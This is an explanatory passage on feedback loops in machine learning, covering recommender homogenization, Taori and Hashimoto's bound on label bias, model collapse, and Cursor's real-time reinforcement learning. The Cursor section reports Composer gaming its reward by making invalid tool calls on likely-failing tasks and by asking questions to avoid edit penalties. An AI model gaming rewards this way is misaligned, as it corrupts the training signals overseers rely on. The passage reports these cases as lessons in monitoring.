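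Other studies disagree about how much feedback narrows people's choices. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) reports that training on behavior shaped by earlier recommendations made users more alike, and that the effect grew with more rounds. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues simulated repeated retraining with Amazon purchase data in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025). Each person bought a wider range of products, but purchases overall concentrated on a few popular ones. In one setting of *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender that learned from random pairs of users and items made people more alike than one that learned from its own recommendations, so feedback can't be the only cause of uniformity.

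*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes three months of live tests on a short-video platform with billions of users. When the system showed more videos it was uncertain about, new and less popular videos got more exposure, and users' long-term experience improved. The usual recommender hadn't collapsed, but it had evidently been limiting what it could learn about.

### Model output in later training sets

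*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyzes a slower loop. People post photographs online, and a model tags some of them. Developers later collect the photographs and their tags and train a new version from scratch. The photographs come from the same distribution every time, so the model affects only the labels in later training data.

Suppose a set of pictures shows twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in a picture reveals which is which. The most accurate classifier labels every new picture "nurse", so the next training set has too many nurses. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the pictures "nurse" is less accurate but preserves the proportions. In the earlier example, hard labels enlarged a small excess of class A. Labels drawn at random from the model's probabilities would have left that excess unchanged on average.

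The condition for stability has two parts, a supply of new human labels and a limit on how much bias each round of training adds. Let every round add $m$ examples with human labels and $k$ with labels from the current model. Let $\delta$ be the most by which a trained model's bias can exceed the bias of its training data. If the bias of the data settles at $b$, the model's bias is at most $b + \delta$. Only the model-labeled share of new examples carries that bias, so at the limit

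$$b = \frac{k}{m+k}\,(b+\delta)$$

which gives $b = k\delta/m$. The model's own bias is then at most

$$b + \delta = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds follow. If the model supplies 80% of the new labels, the bias can grow to five times $\delta$. Without any human labels, as on a test stream, the formula gives no limit.

To test this, Taori and Hashimoto used labeled photographs of people doing activities such as cooking. They chose activities for which people had labeled about 70% of the participants as female. The first model predicted "female" for about 90%, so $\delta$ was about 20 percentage points. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the theoretical limit was 100 points above the true share, too high to rule out any result. After 16 rounds under this condition, the model predicted "female" for 97%. When people supplied half of the new labels, it still reached 95%.

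The feedback loop was much weaker on CIFAR images with too many dogs, where the first model predicted classes in nearly the same proportions as its training data. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy improved because the training set had grown tenfold.

Each of these models starts afresh, so the harm passes from one to the next only through the data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the same route of harm in generative models that train on the output of earlier generations, where the whole text can be artificial, not only the label. In the test-time training experiments by Luo and colleagues, a single model's updates damage its weights within one stream. Developers could undo that damage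 by restoring the old weights, but this wouldn't clean a contaminated training set.

### Models that update after release

The severe failures described above all happened in simulations or laboratory tests. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has reported milder failures in a product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards for its coding model, Composer, and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. AI Beat covered the system in *The Agent Learns to Dodge* (March 2026).

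The first failure involved tool calls, such as requests to read a file or run a command. The training program discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The company discovered this through monitoring and changed the reward to stop the rate of editing from falling steeply.

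In both cases, the model's behavior affected which mistakes training could penalize, much as a classifier's confidence affects which pseudo-labels pass a filter. But the rewards came from users rather than the model's own predictions, so the labels were not self-confirming. Neither case led to collapse. In a comparison on live users, updates to Composer 1.5 increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. The company also tests every version before release, so it can reject a damaged one.

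Rewards from users can be hard to interpret when the model affects how often it receives them. Cursor retrained Tab, a model that suggests code as people type, on how users responded to its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly have changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. The higher rate could come mainly from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. This is useful, but the model gets no feedback on the suggestions it no longer makes.
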